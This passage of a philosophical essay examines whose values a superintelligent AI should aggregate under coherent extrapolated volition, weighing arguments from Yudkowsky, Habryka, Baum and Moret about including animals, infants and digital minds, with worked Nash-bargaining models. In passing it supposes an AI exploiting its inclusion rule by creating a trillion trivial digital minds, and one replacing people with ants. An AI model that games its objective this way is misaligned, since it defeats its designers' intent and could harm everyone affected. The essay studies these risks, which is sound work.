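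Every moral rule depends in practice on people who care enough to keep it, as Cohen could reply, but Tanner's objection also applies to the reason for the protection. Suppose that Bob loses interest in Rosko, and he and Jane agree to end her duties. If Jane owed money to a third person, she and Bob could not cancel the debt without that person's consent. Jane is supposed to owe her duties to Rosko, yet nothing in the bargain seems to protect him in a similar way. A defender of Cohen could make secondary standing permanent once granted, but would need to explain why self-interested parties would bind themselves in that way.

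The table shows whom each repair would reach if its own assumptions held.

| Repair | Infants | Severely disabled adults | Pets | Wild animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veil that hides species and rationality | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trustees | Yes | Yes | Yes | Those with a point of view |
| Stark's constitutional minimum | Rawls already includes them | Yes, on a wide idea of a person | No | No |
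| Becker's insurance | Most, as future contributors | Those disabled after joining | No | No |
| Silvers and Francis on trust | Perhaps | Those able to trust | Perhaps | No |
| Vanderschraaf's convention | Most, as future providers | Possible, but excluding them pays better | Possible, but excluding them pays better | Possible, but excluding them pays better |
| Cohen's secondary standing | If a party insists | If a party insists | If a party insists | Only kinds that parties care about |

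## The case for an AI that aggregates humans only

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) starts with more parties than most of the repaired contracts. Its extrapolation base contains every human now alive, so the six-month-old infant, Sesha and the senile grandfather all have a share, whether or not anybody loves them or gains by including them. Ana and Ben's pigs have no share, and neither does Rosko. A defender of CEV can't justify leaving the animals out on the ground that they have nothing to offer, as a follower of Gauthier would, because Sesha has nothing to offer in Gauthier's sense either. The defender needs some other reason for including only humans.

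### Why not include mammals?

On Arbital, Yudkowsky begins by allowing that people who care about mammals may be mistaken. But if pigs do matter, he argues, humans who knew more and thought longer would realise it. An AI acting on those humans' wishes would then protect pigs, and might work out what pigs themselves would want. Designers who included pigs from the start among the beings whose wishes the AI aggregates would risk making a mistake permanent. In 2004, Yudkowsky also hoped the AI would discover cruel practices that seem normal today, as slavery once did, but that people will come to see as crimes. One of his possible examples was keeping chimpanzees in cages.

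He also warns that someone who cares about pigs' welfare might regret giving pigs a share of control. Nobody knows what a pig would want if it knew more and thought faster. He imagines the animals outvoting the humans and choosing a world in which they become "God-Emperors" and rule over other animals that suffer.

His remaining answer concerns fairness between people who disagree about animals. Suppose that Ben would care about pigs after ideal reflection and Ana would not. In a parliamentary model, each has a share of influence over the future, and Ben can use some of his to protect pigs. He would rather the designers protected pigs from the outset, so that he could use his whole share for other things. Ana could fairly object that he was getting something extra. According to Arbital, the programmers have no particular reason to listen to Ben rather than to her, and taking sides would give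 people with strong moral views a reason to fight over who controls the AI.

Arbital relies most on this last answer, because the other two would also justify programmers in extrapolating only themselves. They could say that if they ought to include the rest of humanity, they would realize it on reflection, and that other people's extrapolated wishes might contain something horrible. To guard against that, Arbital suggests letting the people who contributed to the project veto the result. It then asks why the AI shouldn't first try a base that includes animals, subject to the same veto. Its reply is that mammals don't sponsor the project or decide whether to let it go ahead, and they don't get angry at people who seem to be taking over the world.

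The warning about animals' wishes is also weaker than it looks because it applies to giving pigs votes but not to a rule against crowded sheds. A trustee could defend that rule without knowing what an extrapolated pig would want. A designer who did give animals votes could cap their combined influence at 1 per cent, so that they could never outvote humans. Yudkowsky had a similar worry about what infants would want if the AI extrapolated them in isolation, but he kept them in the extrapolation base.

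### Can human reflection settle the question?

Suppose a group of men built the AI and put only men in the base. They might say that if women ought to have a share, men would realise this on reflection. Women would have good reason to reject the arrangement even if they expected the men to reach the right answer. The argument that human reflection will catch any mistake about pigs seems to have the same fault, since only humans would decide whether any other beings belong in the base.

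Humans have to choose whose values the AI aggregates, because nobody else can. Yudkowsky points out that any statement about what we should care about comes from a human brain. The case for including pigs is also a human argument, and if it is sound, it should persuade humans who think about it for longer. Men who excluded women would be ignoring women's own views about whether they should have a share, whereas pigs have no such views. Extrapolating pigs' values would make the inquiry less biased only if the process turned pigs into creatures that could reason about justice, and it is unclear whether those creatures would still speak for pigs.

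But Arbital goes further, concluding that if humans would not decide to include animals after reflection, then including them "wasn't right". This conclusion depends on Yudkowsky's theory of what "right" means. On that theory, when Ben calls something right, he means that his own extrapolated wishes favour it. If they favour protecting the pigs, then protecting them is right in Ben's sense, even if most other people's extrapolated wishes do not and he is outvoted. Arbital accepts this elsewhere, saying that a minority need not regard the choice of a selfish majority as "ideally righter".

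The answer is therefore only partly circular. We can reasonably rely on human reflection to find out whether pigs matter, but what humans agree on may still be unfair to pigs, because the agreement also reflects what people want for themselves. Ana might conclude that the pigs' suffering is bad and still prefer to use her share of influence for something else.

Yudkowsky could still say that leaving pigs out is the safer mistake. In 2004 he argued that an AI's starting procedure should avoid steps that nobody can reverse later. Humans can admit pigs later, whereas extrapolated pigs might block any attempt to remove them. But if human reflection went wrong, pigs outside the base would have no way to reopen the question. A designer could give pigs a small share that lapses unless humans confirm it after reflection. Humans would still make the final decision, but pigs would be included until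 then.

### Aliens and the dead

Arbital also discusses including every sapient being the AI believes to exist, even those in other universes. Many of them might have wishes as alien as those of an ichneumon wasp, whose larvae eat caterpillars alive. If including them is a good idea, extrapolated humans can do it later. These beings are also not here to protest or withdraw their support from the project.

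The dead are harder for Yudkowsky to exclude because their wishes would be less alien than those of any other group he leaves out. Some of them also contributed to the project, such as the mathematician I. J. Good, an early writer on superintelligent machines. Yudkowsky justifies leaving them out by the need for agreement. "The people who are still alive" is a *Schelling point*, an option that people settle on without negotiation because it stands out to all of them, and it includes everyone in the current political process. The physicist Leo Szilard, for example, "won't rise from the grave and rebuke us" if the designers leave him out, but the AI could reconstruct his wishes and include him if a large majority of extrapolated humans thought that fair.

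A commenter on the Arbital page doubts that living humans are the obvious group to include. Other people could argue for every creature that an AI can plausibly extrapolate, every human who has ever lived, or the people who would have existed in future generations. Someone rich might propose weighting people by their present influence. The commenter thinks none of these options stands out enough to settle the argument. Equal shares for living people have the advantage of being familiar to many people from elections. But elections usually exclude infants, so the analogy doesn't explain why Yudkowsky chose all living humans.

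### People who cannot vote either

Like Szilard, very young children, tribes that have never heard of AI and frozen cryonics patients can't protest or withdraw their support. Arbital gives several reasons for including them anyway. CEV is partly an attempt "to not be a jerk", and ignoring powerless people seems worse when they are alive than when they are dead. They will also be present in the future that the AI shapes. Their relatives might take offence if the designers left them out, and including them keeps the rule for who counts simple.

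The argument about being present in the future also applies to a pig alive when the AI starts. The arguments about relatives and simplicity resemble Carruthers's arguments from social stability and the slippery slope.

The argument about relatives gives longer-lasting protection in Carruthers's version than in the CEV version. Carruthers's society needs parents to keep obeying its rules, so it has a permanent reason to respect their feelings. The designers of a CEV need people's support only until the AI is running. After that, an offended parent may have no way to stop it, so the argument protects infants only if their place in the base is secure by then. It also doesn't protect an uncontacted tribe, which may have no relatives outside to complain. Carruthers gives the tribe's members full standing because they are rational agents, but in relation to the AI project they are more like Hume's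 weak creatures, who could reason but could not make anyone feel their resentment.

Carruthers wanted a simple boundary because he feared that unscrupulous people would use exceptions to exclude rational agents. Yudkowsky wants one because exceptions give people something to fight over. If the designers leave out infants, someone may propose leaving out people who have never heard of AI, and then people who did nothing to help build it. Yudkowsky's argument, like Carruthers's, covers an orphan whom nobody loves, but it includes her to keep peace among other people.

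For pets, the two reasons conflict. Boonin-Vail's argument about animals that people love suggests that excluding a dog would offend some owners as much as excluding a child. Their offence is a reason to include Rosko. But once the base includes dogs, people will ask about horses and pigs, so the wish for a simple boundary is a reason to keep him out.

Arbital's remark about not being a jerk is different because it concerns how one treats the infant, not how other people would react. Carruthers had no such reason to offer. But the remark raises a difficulty for Yudkowsky, because people can also be jerks to pigs.

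### Membership as coordination

Oliver Habryka, who runs the web forum LessWrong, gave the clearest statement of the view that membership has nothing to do with moral status. In 2025 he commented on *Moral Alignment*, a post proposing that AI should be a positive force for all sentient beings, not only humans. Another commenter had called it unjust that CEV draws values only from humans. Habryka replied that this confuses morality with game theory: "It's a question of power, and associated need to coordinate, not caring." He argued that humans are a natural coalition that controls what future AI systems will care about, and that the reason to include all of them is the need to cooperate.

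Habryka thinks each person would ideally like the AI to follow that person's values alone. Ben would like it to follow his, which include concern for pigs. He accepts Ana's values as well because he needs her cooperation to get an AI that cares about his, but he doesn't need the pigs' cooperation. Excluding the pigs leaves open whether they matter. Habryka expects that at least one of the included humans will think they do, and that the pigs will get a share of the future through that person. He allows one possible exception to the humans-only rule, for powerful AI systems with which people have to cooperate.

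Arbital has a similar account of how people might reach agreement. Suppose Alice wants the AI to follow her extrapolated wishes and Bob wants it to follow his. Alice can't win over Carol and Dennis just by saying that morality is on her side. She has to convince them that her extrapolated wishes are closer to theirs than Bob's are. It is simpler for all of them to agree on extrapolating everyone's wishes, especially before anyone knows what the AI will conclude. Pigs have no part in this negotiation because nobody has to persuade them.

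Another commenter on *Moral Alignment* objected that people who talk about CEV don't normally define it by whom they need to cooperate with. The commenter had skimmed the original paper and not found the idea there, and thought Yudkowsky included humanity because he cares about humanity's values. Habryka quoted Arbital's passage on mammals in reply and said that avoiding a destructive failure to coordinate had always been one of CEV's central motivations.

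The 2004 paper partly supports both Habryka and the commenter. Yudkowsky lists among his aims that nobody should have a motive to fight over the AI's starting procedure, which the commenter seems to have missed. But Yudkowsky also says that he values his "friends and fellows", who numbered six billion at the time, and that programmers don't deserve a larger vote than anyone else. The claim about programmers is about fairness, and it would still apply if they were strong enough to ignore everyone else. So Habryka is right that coordination is one of Yudkowsky's reasons, but it isn't the only one. It matters a good deal for infants and pigs which reason determines whose values the AI aggregates.

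### If coordination fixes the base

If the need to cooperate decides who belongs in the base, CEV has the structure of Gauthier's bargain. A and B had no reason to share with C because C could not add to what they produced. Similarly, the builders of an AI have no reason of their own to include an infant, who can neither help nor obstruct the project. The infant is included as a courtesy to other people, because its parents might object or because nobody wants to argue about exceptions.

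Coordination doesn't clearly require this courtesy. Yudkowsky tells Ben to protect pigs by using his own influence. Someone who cared only about coordination could tell parents to do the same for their babies, and give shares only to people over the age of five. That rule is almost as simple as "everyone alive", and most parents would use much of their influence to protect their children. Parents who reply that their child should have her own share are appealing to something other than the need for their cooperation. Coordination also seems to favour larger shares for powerful people, whose support the builders need most.

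Which boundary seems obvious also depends on who is drawing it. Arbital introduces CEV partly by asking how the ancient Greeks, if they had to program a superintelligence, should have avoided forcing their love of glorious death in battle on everyone after them. Extrapolating everyone alive would be a good answer. But to the citizens of Athens, the people in "the current political process" were free adult men, so the boundary that seemed natural to them would have left out women and slaves. Yudkowsky would want them to include everybody, but he could not justify this by saying that everybody was already their Schelling point.

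The best reply for the coordination view is that CEV counts Ben's distaste for the sheds, which Gauthier's bargain would ignore on Eggers's reading. CEV also counts the distaste as it would be if Ben were better informed. Suppose he now dislikes the sheds as much as losing 5 in income, but would dislike them as much as losing 15 if he knew what the pigs go through. The sheds earn 10 more than the yards, so the pair would keep the sheds based on his present feelings but choose the yards based on his extrapolated ones.

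Habryka's view also avoids Gauthier's conclusion that beings outside the bargain fall outside morality. Habryka's claim is only about whose cooperation people need, so he can consistently hold that pigs have full moral standing. He keeps apart the two questions that Nussbaum accused contract theorists of merging.

This difference is substantial, but pigs still depend on whatever concern the parties have for them. Infants are better off, because an infant in the base keeps its share even if its parents lose interest. Rosko had no such security, because Bob and Jane could agree to end Jane's duties to him. But the infant's share isn't completely safe. Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2004 that a selfish majority might vote to rewrite the AI's procedure to include only themselves.

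### If fairness fixes the base

Yudkowsky has another argument for including all humans, which would apply even if nobody could make trouble. Suppose a man called Dennis says it would be fair for him to own the world. Yudkowsky imagines asking everyone else for advice and deleting each adviser's name from their advice before he reads it. No adviser can then tell him to give them the world, and he doubts that anyone would advise him to listen to Dennis.

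He applies the same idea to a team of al-Qaeda programmers who are cautious enough to fear their own mistakes. He would want them to extrapolate everyone, so he ought to do the same himself. They would like him to extrapolate only Muslims, but they know he would never accept that, so they would also settle for extrapolating everyone. The test works somewhat like Rawls's veil of ignorance in that it stops people from choosing a rule just because it names them.

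On this view, infants and uncontacted tribes belong in the base for their own sake. But the test doesn't exclude pigs. The rule "Include everyone who can suffer" names no one in particular, and a vegan could offer it as advice to any programmer. All the advisers are human, so none has a selfish reason to object to the word "human" in the rule. Regan made a similar complaint about Rawls's parties, who know their species when they choose principles. If fairness determines who belongs in the base, Yudkowsky needs a further reason to leave animals out.

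*AI, Alignment, and Ethics*, a series of posts on LessWrong, proposes evolved sapience as a principled way for a society to choose which beings an AI should work for. It also says that including all sentient animals is incredibly hard, so "sadly, for now" animals need a more pragmatic approach. That difficulty is a reason to wait, but it doesn't show that excluding them is fair. A six-month-old doesn't have sapience yet and Sesha may never have much of it, so the criterion has the same problem as Rawls's moral personality. It would also seem to admit sapient aliens, whom Yudkowsky leaves out.

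A better reply is that being fair to someone doesn't always mean giving them a share of control. An adult who has views about how the world should go can fairly complain if others ignore those views. A pig has no such views, and we treat it fairly by giving its suffering proper weight. Infants have no such views yet, but they will probably form some and then have to live in the world that others chose. This justifies treating most infants differently from pigs without assuming that pigs matter less. It does not explain why Sesha would be included, unless she too has wishes about her life that an AI could extrapolate. In that case, a pig may have such wishes as well.

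Even for pigs, the reply succeeds only if something ensures that their suffering gets proper weight. A legislature can exclude infants from voting and still guarantee their rights in a constitution. Yudkowsky refuses to write any guarantee into the AI's starting procedure, for humans or for animals. He thinks that if he listed ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. Humans can instead use their share of influence to protect themselves, but pigs have neither a share nor a guarantee.

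Yudkowsky could rightly answer that a guarantee for pigs would impose the programmers' opinion about pigs on everybody else, but leaving pigs out of the base is also a choice the programmers make for everybody else. He concedes the general point: "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." He can defend that decision as the one most likely to prevent a fight, but then he is relying on coordination again, and the infant's place depends on what other people will put up with.

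## The case for making non-humans parties

Yudkowsky concedes that handing decisions to humanity is itself a decision. Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, argues that it is several decisions, and that designers cannot leave them to the AI. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) treats CEV as a form of *social choice*, which means turning many individuals' views into one decision for the group. The designers have to choose whose views count (*standing*), how the AI finds out what those views are (*measurement*), and how it combines them (*aggregation*). Standing in Baum's sense means being a party, which is different from moral standing.

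### A vote cannot settle who votes

Suppose a village has 10 landowners and 20 tenants, and someone proposes that tenants should vote in village elections. All the tenants support the proposal, but only 3 landowners do. If the landowners decide, the proposal fails by 7 votes to 3. If everyone decides, it passes by 23 to 7. The village could first vote on who should take part in this decision, but it would then have to decide who takes part in that earlier vote.

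A restricted electorate can still choose to widen itself. Baum notes that women in the United States and elsewhere first got the vote because men voted to give it to them. Yudkowsky hopes that extrapolated humans would do something similar for pigs if pigs deserve it. But Baum argues that the men could equally have voted no, and their verdict would have come from an electorate that somebody had already chosen. In a later paper, *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (2024), Baum argues that settling standing by appealing to society's values is circular, because nobody can say what those values are before deciding who belongs to the society.

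This shows that designers need a reason to leave pigs out, just as they would need one to include them, but not that pigs should have a vote. Baum also lists giving standing only to one's allies as a way of rigging the result. A vegan programmer who added pigs to outvote meat-eaters would be open to this charge, as would a meat-eater who left them out to keep vegans weak.

Whether AI learns values from non-humans as well as humans may matter a great deal. Robots were already managing some livestock by 2016. Baum thinks that if robots learn their values only from humans, they could continue the abuse of farm animals, or make it worse by copying the management and replacing farmhands who feel some sympathy for the animals. Robots that also learned from the livestock might find gentler methods that are just as productive. In an extreme case, they might conclude that they should set the animals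 free.

### Sentientist coherent extrapolated volition

Baum leaves the choice of parties open. Moret (2023) argues in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* for including every sentient being, meaning every being that can have good or bad experiences. Under his proposal, Sentientist Coherent Extrapolated Volition (SCEV), the AI would do what these beings would all want if they had much longer to think, in better conditions.

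Adrià Moret assumes that all sentient beings matter morally and that it is extremely important to avoid *s-risks*, risks of suffering on a scale far beyond anything in Earth's history. He then considers CEV with a base of only men, or of only the chief executive of the company that builds the AI. In either case, the people left out would count only to the extent that those included came to care about them. Moret thinks this is a strong reason to prefer a base of all humans, and that the same reasoning favours extending the base to all sentient beings.

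Moret thinks the danger is greater for animals than for excluded humans, since people tend to care most about those who are close and similar to them. He asks us to imagine that men had treated women as people now treat farm animals, making them suffer throughout their lives and killing almost all of them before adulthood, for a trivial pleasure. We would then have more reason to fear what an AI would do if it followed only men's considered wishes. He thinks factory farming should lower our confidence in humanity's considered wishes in the same way.

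SCEV also needs a rule for beings who do not exist yet. Moret proposes that, at any time, the AI should do whatever it expects will best fulfil the extrapolated wishes of all sentient beings who exist then. If its action brings new beings into existence, the AI includes their extrapolated wishes and works out again what to do.

Under Moret's rule, only the existing parties decide whether the AI creates new minds, and they would know that the newcomers could outvote them. The AI could exploit a simpler rule of serving everyone who will exist after it has acted. It could create a trillion digital minds that want only to count to ten, let them count, and ignore everybody else.

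To join the base, a being needs only a non-negligible chance of being sentient. On its own, this test would give a dust mite the same share as a person. In an online discussion of the paper, Moret quoted a passage, cut from the published version, that sets the degree of inclusion by multiplication:

weight = p × s

p is the probability that the being is sentient, and s is how strong its interest would be if it were. Suppose s is 10 for both a pig and a beetle, while p is 0.99 for the pig and 0.2 for the beetle. The pig's interest then counts for 9.9 and the beetle's for 2. Moret adds that anyone estimating p should allow for how often people have wrongly denied that beings unlike themselves had interests.

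To extrapolate a pig's preferences, the AI would build a detailed model of the pig's mind, then change the model to represent a pig that knew more and thought faster, without altering the pig itself. Moret argues that if this is possible for human minds, it should be possible for simpler ones, and that every sentient being at least wants to have good experiences and avoid bad ones. He admits that nobody knows what a squirrel's extrapolated preferences would look like.

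### Comparing the risks

Under CEV, humans might want to fill other planets with wildlife, most of which might suffer badly. They might also run simulations detailed enough to contain suffering minds, or the AI might create suffering programs inside itself because they were useful. Moret gives three reasons why non-humans are more likely than excluded humans to suffer on a vast scale. Digital minds are easy to copy. Wild animals' suffering can continue for generations without anyone sustaining it, whereas humans would try to escape or stop having children. It is also harder to tell whether a beetle or a program is suffering.

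If the victims were in the base, their wish not to suffer would count directly. Suppose humans wanted forests on another planet and the AI planted them. Once the forests contained suffering animals, those animals would join the base, and Moret expects that the AI would almost certainly stop their suffering. He concludes that s-risks from the AI's own actions would become almost impossible under SCEV.

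By contrast, *Does focusing on animal welfare make sense if you're AI-pilled?* argues that animals will probably not play a very important role in the worst futures, and that the deliberate torture of large numbers of humans would be worse than the incidental suffering of animals in rainforests. But Moret's argument also covers digital minds modelled on humans, which CEV leaves out too if they don't exist when the AI starts.

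Moret calls his reasons for implementing SCEV *pro tanto*, meaning that other reasons may outweigh them, so he does not claim that designers should implement it. He describes two reasons that might outweigh his. First, an attempt at SCEV could go slightly wrong. An AI built to value digital minds might create enormous numbers of them and fail to detect that they were suffering, or a mistake might reverse its goal and make it work against everything sentient beings want. Second, people who strongly prefer CEV might fight the proposal, and the backlash could leave animals worse off than if nobody had tried.

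The possibility of accidents considerably weakens the argument from s-risks. If the disasters would be about equally bad, SCEV is safer only if attempting it, with the risk of accidents included, is less likely to lead to astronomical suffering than CEV is. Moret makes a good case that the chance under CEV is not negligible, but the same seems true of an attempt at SCEV, and he estimates neither chance. The scale of the harm then doesn't help us choose between the two proposals. Moret was right not to give a verdict, and in the online discussion he said that critics had lowered his confidence that SCEV would be best overall.

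### A say, or only concern?

Moret rejects the charge that SCEV is undemocratic, on the principle that everyone affected by a decision has a claim to have their interests taken into account. But humans could take pigs' interests into account by appointing a trustee or banning crowded sheds, without making the pigs parties to the contract.

In the pig farm example, suppose the pigs join Ana and Ben's bargain as a single third party whose disagreement point is that there is no farm and they are never born. If life in the sheds is worse than never being born, the Nash rule excludes the sheds, because no deal may leave a party below its disagreement point. If life in the sheds is just worth living, the pigs' gain becomes a third factor in the product. Ana's and Ben's gains multiply to 1,600 with the sheds and 1,225 with the yards, so the rule selects the yards if the pigs gain more than about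 1.31 times as much there as in the sheds. Ben's feelings about the sheds no longer matter. A rule against crowded sheds would produce the same farm, but somebody would have to think of it and persuade the programmers to include it.

Gordon Worley's 2025 proposal of "moral alignment", which Habryka criticised, seems to require only that AI be concerned for non-humans. Worley, who credits the idea to Ronen Bar, had assumed that an AI aligned with humans would look after animals because humans care about them. He came to worry that it might ignore factory farming and the suffering of shrimp, since many people don't seem to care much about either. So he wants the AI to be directly good for all sentient beings, but he doesn't say that shrimp should help choose its goals.

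One commenter on Worley's post wanted human-like sapient beings to be parties, roughly those who would fit into the Federation in *Star Trek*, but observed that few people want a mollusc's values to count as much as their own. The commenter argued that if only a quarter of the thinking, feeling beings in a society were human, treating the other three quarters as secondary would clearly be wrong. Habryka thought the question of animals could wait until people were much wiser. The commenter replied that it might then be too late, because only humans would decide whether to admit anyone else.

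The middle view handles well the case of a digital mind that can argue for its own inclusion. But Sesha may fail a test of sapience. If being human is enough to include her, there must be a separate reason to include the digital mind. That reason could be fairness, but fairness might then require something for the pig too.

Researchers have also called for present AI systems to show concern for animals. Singer and Tse (2023), in *Including animals in ethics applied to AI*, found no discussion of animals in 77 courses on AI or computer ethics. Only 7 of more than 200 papers and books discussed them, as did only one of 72 statements of principles, from the Serbian government. Tse, Moret, Soenke Ziesche and Singer (2025), in *AI Alignment*, want developers to give AI systems at least a basic concern for animal welfare, and argue that we should prevent harm to animals when we can do so without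 significant sacrifice. They have since explained that they asked for a "basic" level for practical reasons and don't think concern must stop there in principle.

Some researchers are already trying to train this concern into language models. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes training that links the idea of a helpful assistant with compassion towards animals, and offers a 26-question test on animal welfare. But *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) reports that later training can weaken this compassion, and that training for helpfulness weakens it more than training on code does. A share in the extrapolation base would not depend on the AI's compassion, but it would depend on the AI continuing to follow its designers' procedure, which later training might also change.

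### Animals' wishes about their own extrapolation

Fred hopes to outgrow his hatred of Steve, so the AI can leave it out when it extrapolates his values. Bob's dog Rosko has no such hopes about his own feelings. An AI could model a much cleverer Rosko who stays devoted to Bob, or one whose devotion fades as he learns more. These two versions of Rosko might want different things, and nothing in the real Rosko's mind seems to determine which one represents him. The designers would have even more to decide for a worm.

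Moret replies that humans can't work out their own extrapolated wishes either, and that the improved models would have the abilities the originals lack. This explains how the AI could find the answer if there is one, but not what would make one path of improvement the right one for Rosko or for an infant.

Baum raises the related problem of how to measure animals' values. Cows and frogs can't answer questionnaires. An AI could watch their behaviour or scan their brains, but its designers would need to make sweeping assumptions to infer their values from the results.

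These difficulties weaken the case for giving animals a say, but hardly affect the case for counting their interests. We can know that crowded sheds make pigs suffer without extrapolating what pigs would want. Moret's case about s-risks relies mainly on the wish not to suffer, which needs less extrapolation than anything else an animal might want, so a rule against severe suffering could provide much of the same protection. Unlike such a rule, SCEV would also cover kinds of minds and harm that nobody foresaw when writing it.

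Relying on human concern alone also means that someone else decides what is good for an animal. One question in the debate over *What would an animal-aligned AI be aligned to?* is whether to alter animals' nervous systems if this would nearly eliminate their suffering. An extrapolated animal might have a view on this, if designers could find a trustworthy way to do the extrapolation.

### Predators and numbers

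Yudkowsky feared that animals' wishes might be horrible, and spiders, for example, do seem to want insects wrapped in silk. Moret answers that the prey would be in the base too, and that their wish to avoid intense suffering would be stronger than the predators' wish to hunt. Predators would therefore be unlikely to get their way on a large scale.

But a critic on LessWrong pointed out that if the prey's interests prevail, predators must either die out or live on substitutes that they may refuse to eat. Parasites are a harder case because some cannot live without injuring their hosts. Moret is willing to accept large interventions in nature. The fear that predators would give the AI violent goals applies only if they have a say, but the conflict between a cat and a mouse remains even if the AI merely counts their interests.

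The same critic cited an estimate of 20 quadrillion ants, or about 2.5 million for every human. If an ant has a 1 in 10 chance of being sentient, and a sentient ant's interests are as strong as a person's, then ants would outweigh humans by about 250,000 to 1 under Moret's weighting. An ant also needs around ten million times fewer resources than a person, so the AI might do best by replacing people with ants.

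Moret replied that extrapolated ants might want very different things from actual ants. He added that the AI would look for an outcome that fitted everyone's wishes together, and would allow human extinction only if no more coherent outcome were physically possible. He thought this unlikely but conceded that it was a real worry. His answer is not reassuring, because it depends on what extrapolated ants would want, which nobody knows.

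Bargaining would protect humans somewhat better than adding up weights. If 100 pigs joined Ana and Ben's bargain as separate parties, the product would contain 100 extra factors. The yards would then beat the sheds if each pig gained only about 0.27 per cent more there, so the pigs would have far more influence than the farmers. But Ana would still get at least the 20 she could earn from barley, and Ben would get at least zero.

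The objection from numbers also applies to counting interests, since a utilitarian who adds up the welfare of ants has the same problem. The objection is in one respect easier to answer for votes, because constitutions often keep large groups from controlling everything. Baum gives the example of the US Senate, where each state has two seats whatever its population. A cap on the animals' combined influence would work similarly. A cap on how much their suffering matters is harder to justify, because one ant's pain is no milder when there are more ants.

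A cap on votes still needs a better justification than the wish to avoid being outvoted. Baum considers AIs that could copy themselves until they outnumbered humans, and compares excluding them for that reason alone to apartheid, under which a white minority in South Africa denied the vote to the black majority. A designer could argue that ants have no views about how the world should be run, but could not say the same of an AI capable of reasoning about politics.

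### Who is sentient, and why it should matter

Sentience has no agreed boundary. Baum describes the research on fish as inconclusive and cites some evidence of sentience in crayfish, while Moret's critic asked about amoebas. Multiplying each being's weight by its probability of sentience avoids drawing a sharp line, but somebody must still estimate the probabilities. If the designers' estimate for ants rose from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the ants' total weight would increase tenfold.

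This uncertainty affects both whose welfare people should consider and who should get a say, but mistakes about who gets a say could do more damage. If people wrongly think that crayfish can suffer, they waste some effort on killing them gently, whereas wrongly giving crayfish a share of control changes the outcome for everyone. "Everything that might be sentient" is also a much weaker Schelling point than "all living humans", although the gap could shrink if people create digital copies of human minds.

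The critic's most basic complaint was that Moret assumes what he needs to prove. Someone who thinks only humans matter can consistently say that animal pain has no moral importance and that neither animals' votes nor their interests should count. Moret answered that he was writing for people who already accept that animals matter, and that many of them still oppose including animals in the base. His argument isn't circular for that audience, but it has little force for anyone who denies that animals matter.

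Another critic asked where the reason to go beyond human values could come from. If humans would care about pigs on reflection, CEV already includes that concern. If they wouldn't, Moret seems to be asking people to act against their own considered values.

Ben has a reason to want the pigs in the base, because his own values favour protecting them but he can't be sure that most other people's would. A man who cared about women would have the same kind of reason to reject a base of only men, even though he would be in it himself. This gives Ana no reason to agree, so if the builders need her support, Ben may have to offer her something in return.

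## What a bargain among humans gives to those outside it

How much Ben can win for the pigs depends on what he can offer Ana, how many people feel as he does, and what happens if the talks fail. Two small models make this precise. They are original illustrations, not taken from the bargaining literature, and they use the Nash rule because it is easy to calculate with, although CEV does not require it.

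### Dividing a stock of resources

Suppose n people have one unit of resources to divide, and nobody gets anything if they fail to agree. A selfish person who receives a share x has a utility of √x, so each extra bit is worth less to her than the last. The other k people are carers. Each carer keeps a share y for herself and also cares about z, the total that goes to animals. Her utility is √y + a√z, where a measures the strength of her concern. The animals have no utility of their own in the model. The Nash rule picks the division that maximises

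(√x)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × (√y + a√z)ᵏ

and the shares have to add up, so (n − k)x + ky + z = 1.

Suppose the carers have an amount S between them, to split between themselves and the animals. If each of them gives up a tiny amount e, the animals gain ke. Each carer then loses e/(2√y) in utility from her own share and gains a × ke/(2√z) from the animals' share. At the best split the loss equals the gain, so √z = ka√y, and therefore z = k²a²y. Since ky + z = S, each carer keeps

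y = S / (k(1 + ka²))

and her utility works out as √(S/k) × √(1 + ka²).

The factor √(1 + ka²) doesn't depend on S. It multiplies the Nash product by the same number whatever the carers receive, so it has no effect on which division wins. Without it, the problem is the same as dividing the unit among n selfish people, and the Nash rule gives each of them a budget of 1/n. So x = 1/n, S = k/n, and

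z = (k/n) × ka² / (1 + ka²)

The table gives the results for ten people when a is 1/2. The last column shows what the animals would get if each carer received a tenth and then decided separately how much to give away.

| Carers | Each selfish person gets | Each carer keeps | Animals get | Animals get if carers give separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
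| 2 | 0.1 | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.022 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.044 | 0.278 | 0.024 |
| 10 | – | 0.029 | 0.714 | 0.024 |

Selfish people give up none of their share for the animals, however many carers there are. The animals get at most k/n, because even a carer who wanted nothing for herself could give only her own share of 1/n. If nobody cares, the animals get nothing, whether there are ten of them or ten billion. Their number and their suffering affect the result only if they affect a.

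The animals' share more than triples when a second carer joins the first. Each carer values everything the animals receive, whoever gives it, so when two carers give jointly, each gets two units of help for every unit she gives up. When they give separately, each would rather leave it to the other. *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the long-term effects of advanced AI, describes the same effect on a larger scale. In its example, a million people each own a galaxy, and each values simulations of herself a thousand times as much as a shared good that everybody wants. Acting alone, each uses her whole galaxy for herself. If they all switch to the shared good, each gets a million times as much of something she values a thousandth as much, so by her own values she is a thousand times better off.

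Bargaining therefore does a lot for outsiders whom many people care about a little. But it provides whatever shared goods people happen to want. If most people like the look of wild forests and never think about the lives of the animals in them, they will fund forests for the same reason. Forethought also warns that the result depends on the shape of people's preferences, since someone who always gives a fixed fraction of her income won't give more when her gift goes further.

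The finding that the selfish give up nothing also depends on the square roots. Suppose there is one selfish person and one carer, with a equal to 1. The formula gives the selfish person 1/2, the carer 1/4 and the animals 1/4. If the carer's concern doesn't taper off, so that her utility is √y + z, the Nash rule gives the selfish person 5/12 and the animals 1/3, while the carer still keeps 1/4. The animals' extra twelfth comes from the selfish person, because the Nash rule gives more to a party whose wants are harder to satisfy. So a carer who is unusually hard to satisfy can make others contribute, though the animals' own needs still have no effect.

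Animals do better from a bargain than from a majority vote when few people care about them, but may do better from a vote when most people do. A single carer would lose any vote on taxes, but under the Nash rule she still gets a budget of her own. If six of the ten were carers, they could vote to tax the other four, which the Nash rule doesn't allow.

### Paying someone to stop

The other model concerns a harmful practice rather than a gift. Suppose only Ana farms, and Ben is her neighbour. Keeping a pig in a crowded shed benefits Ana by 10, distresses Ben by 4 and harms the pig by 100. Ana and Ben can pay each other, and a payment is worth the same to the payer and the recipient.

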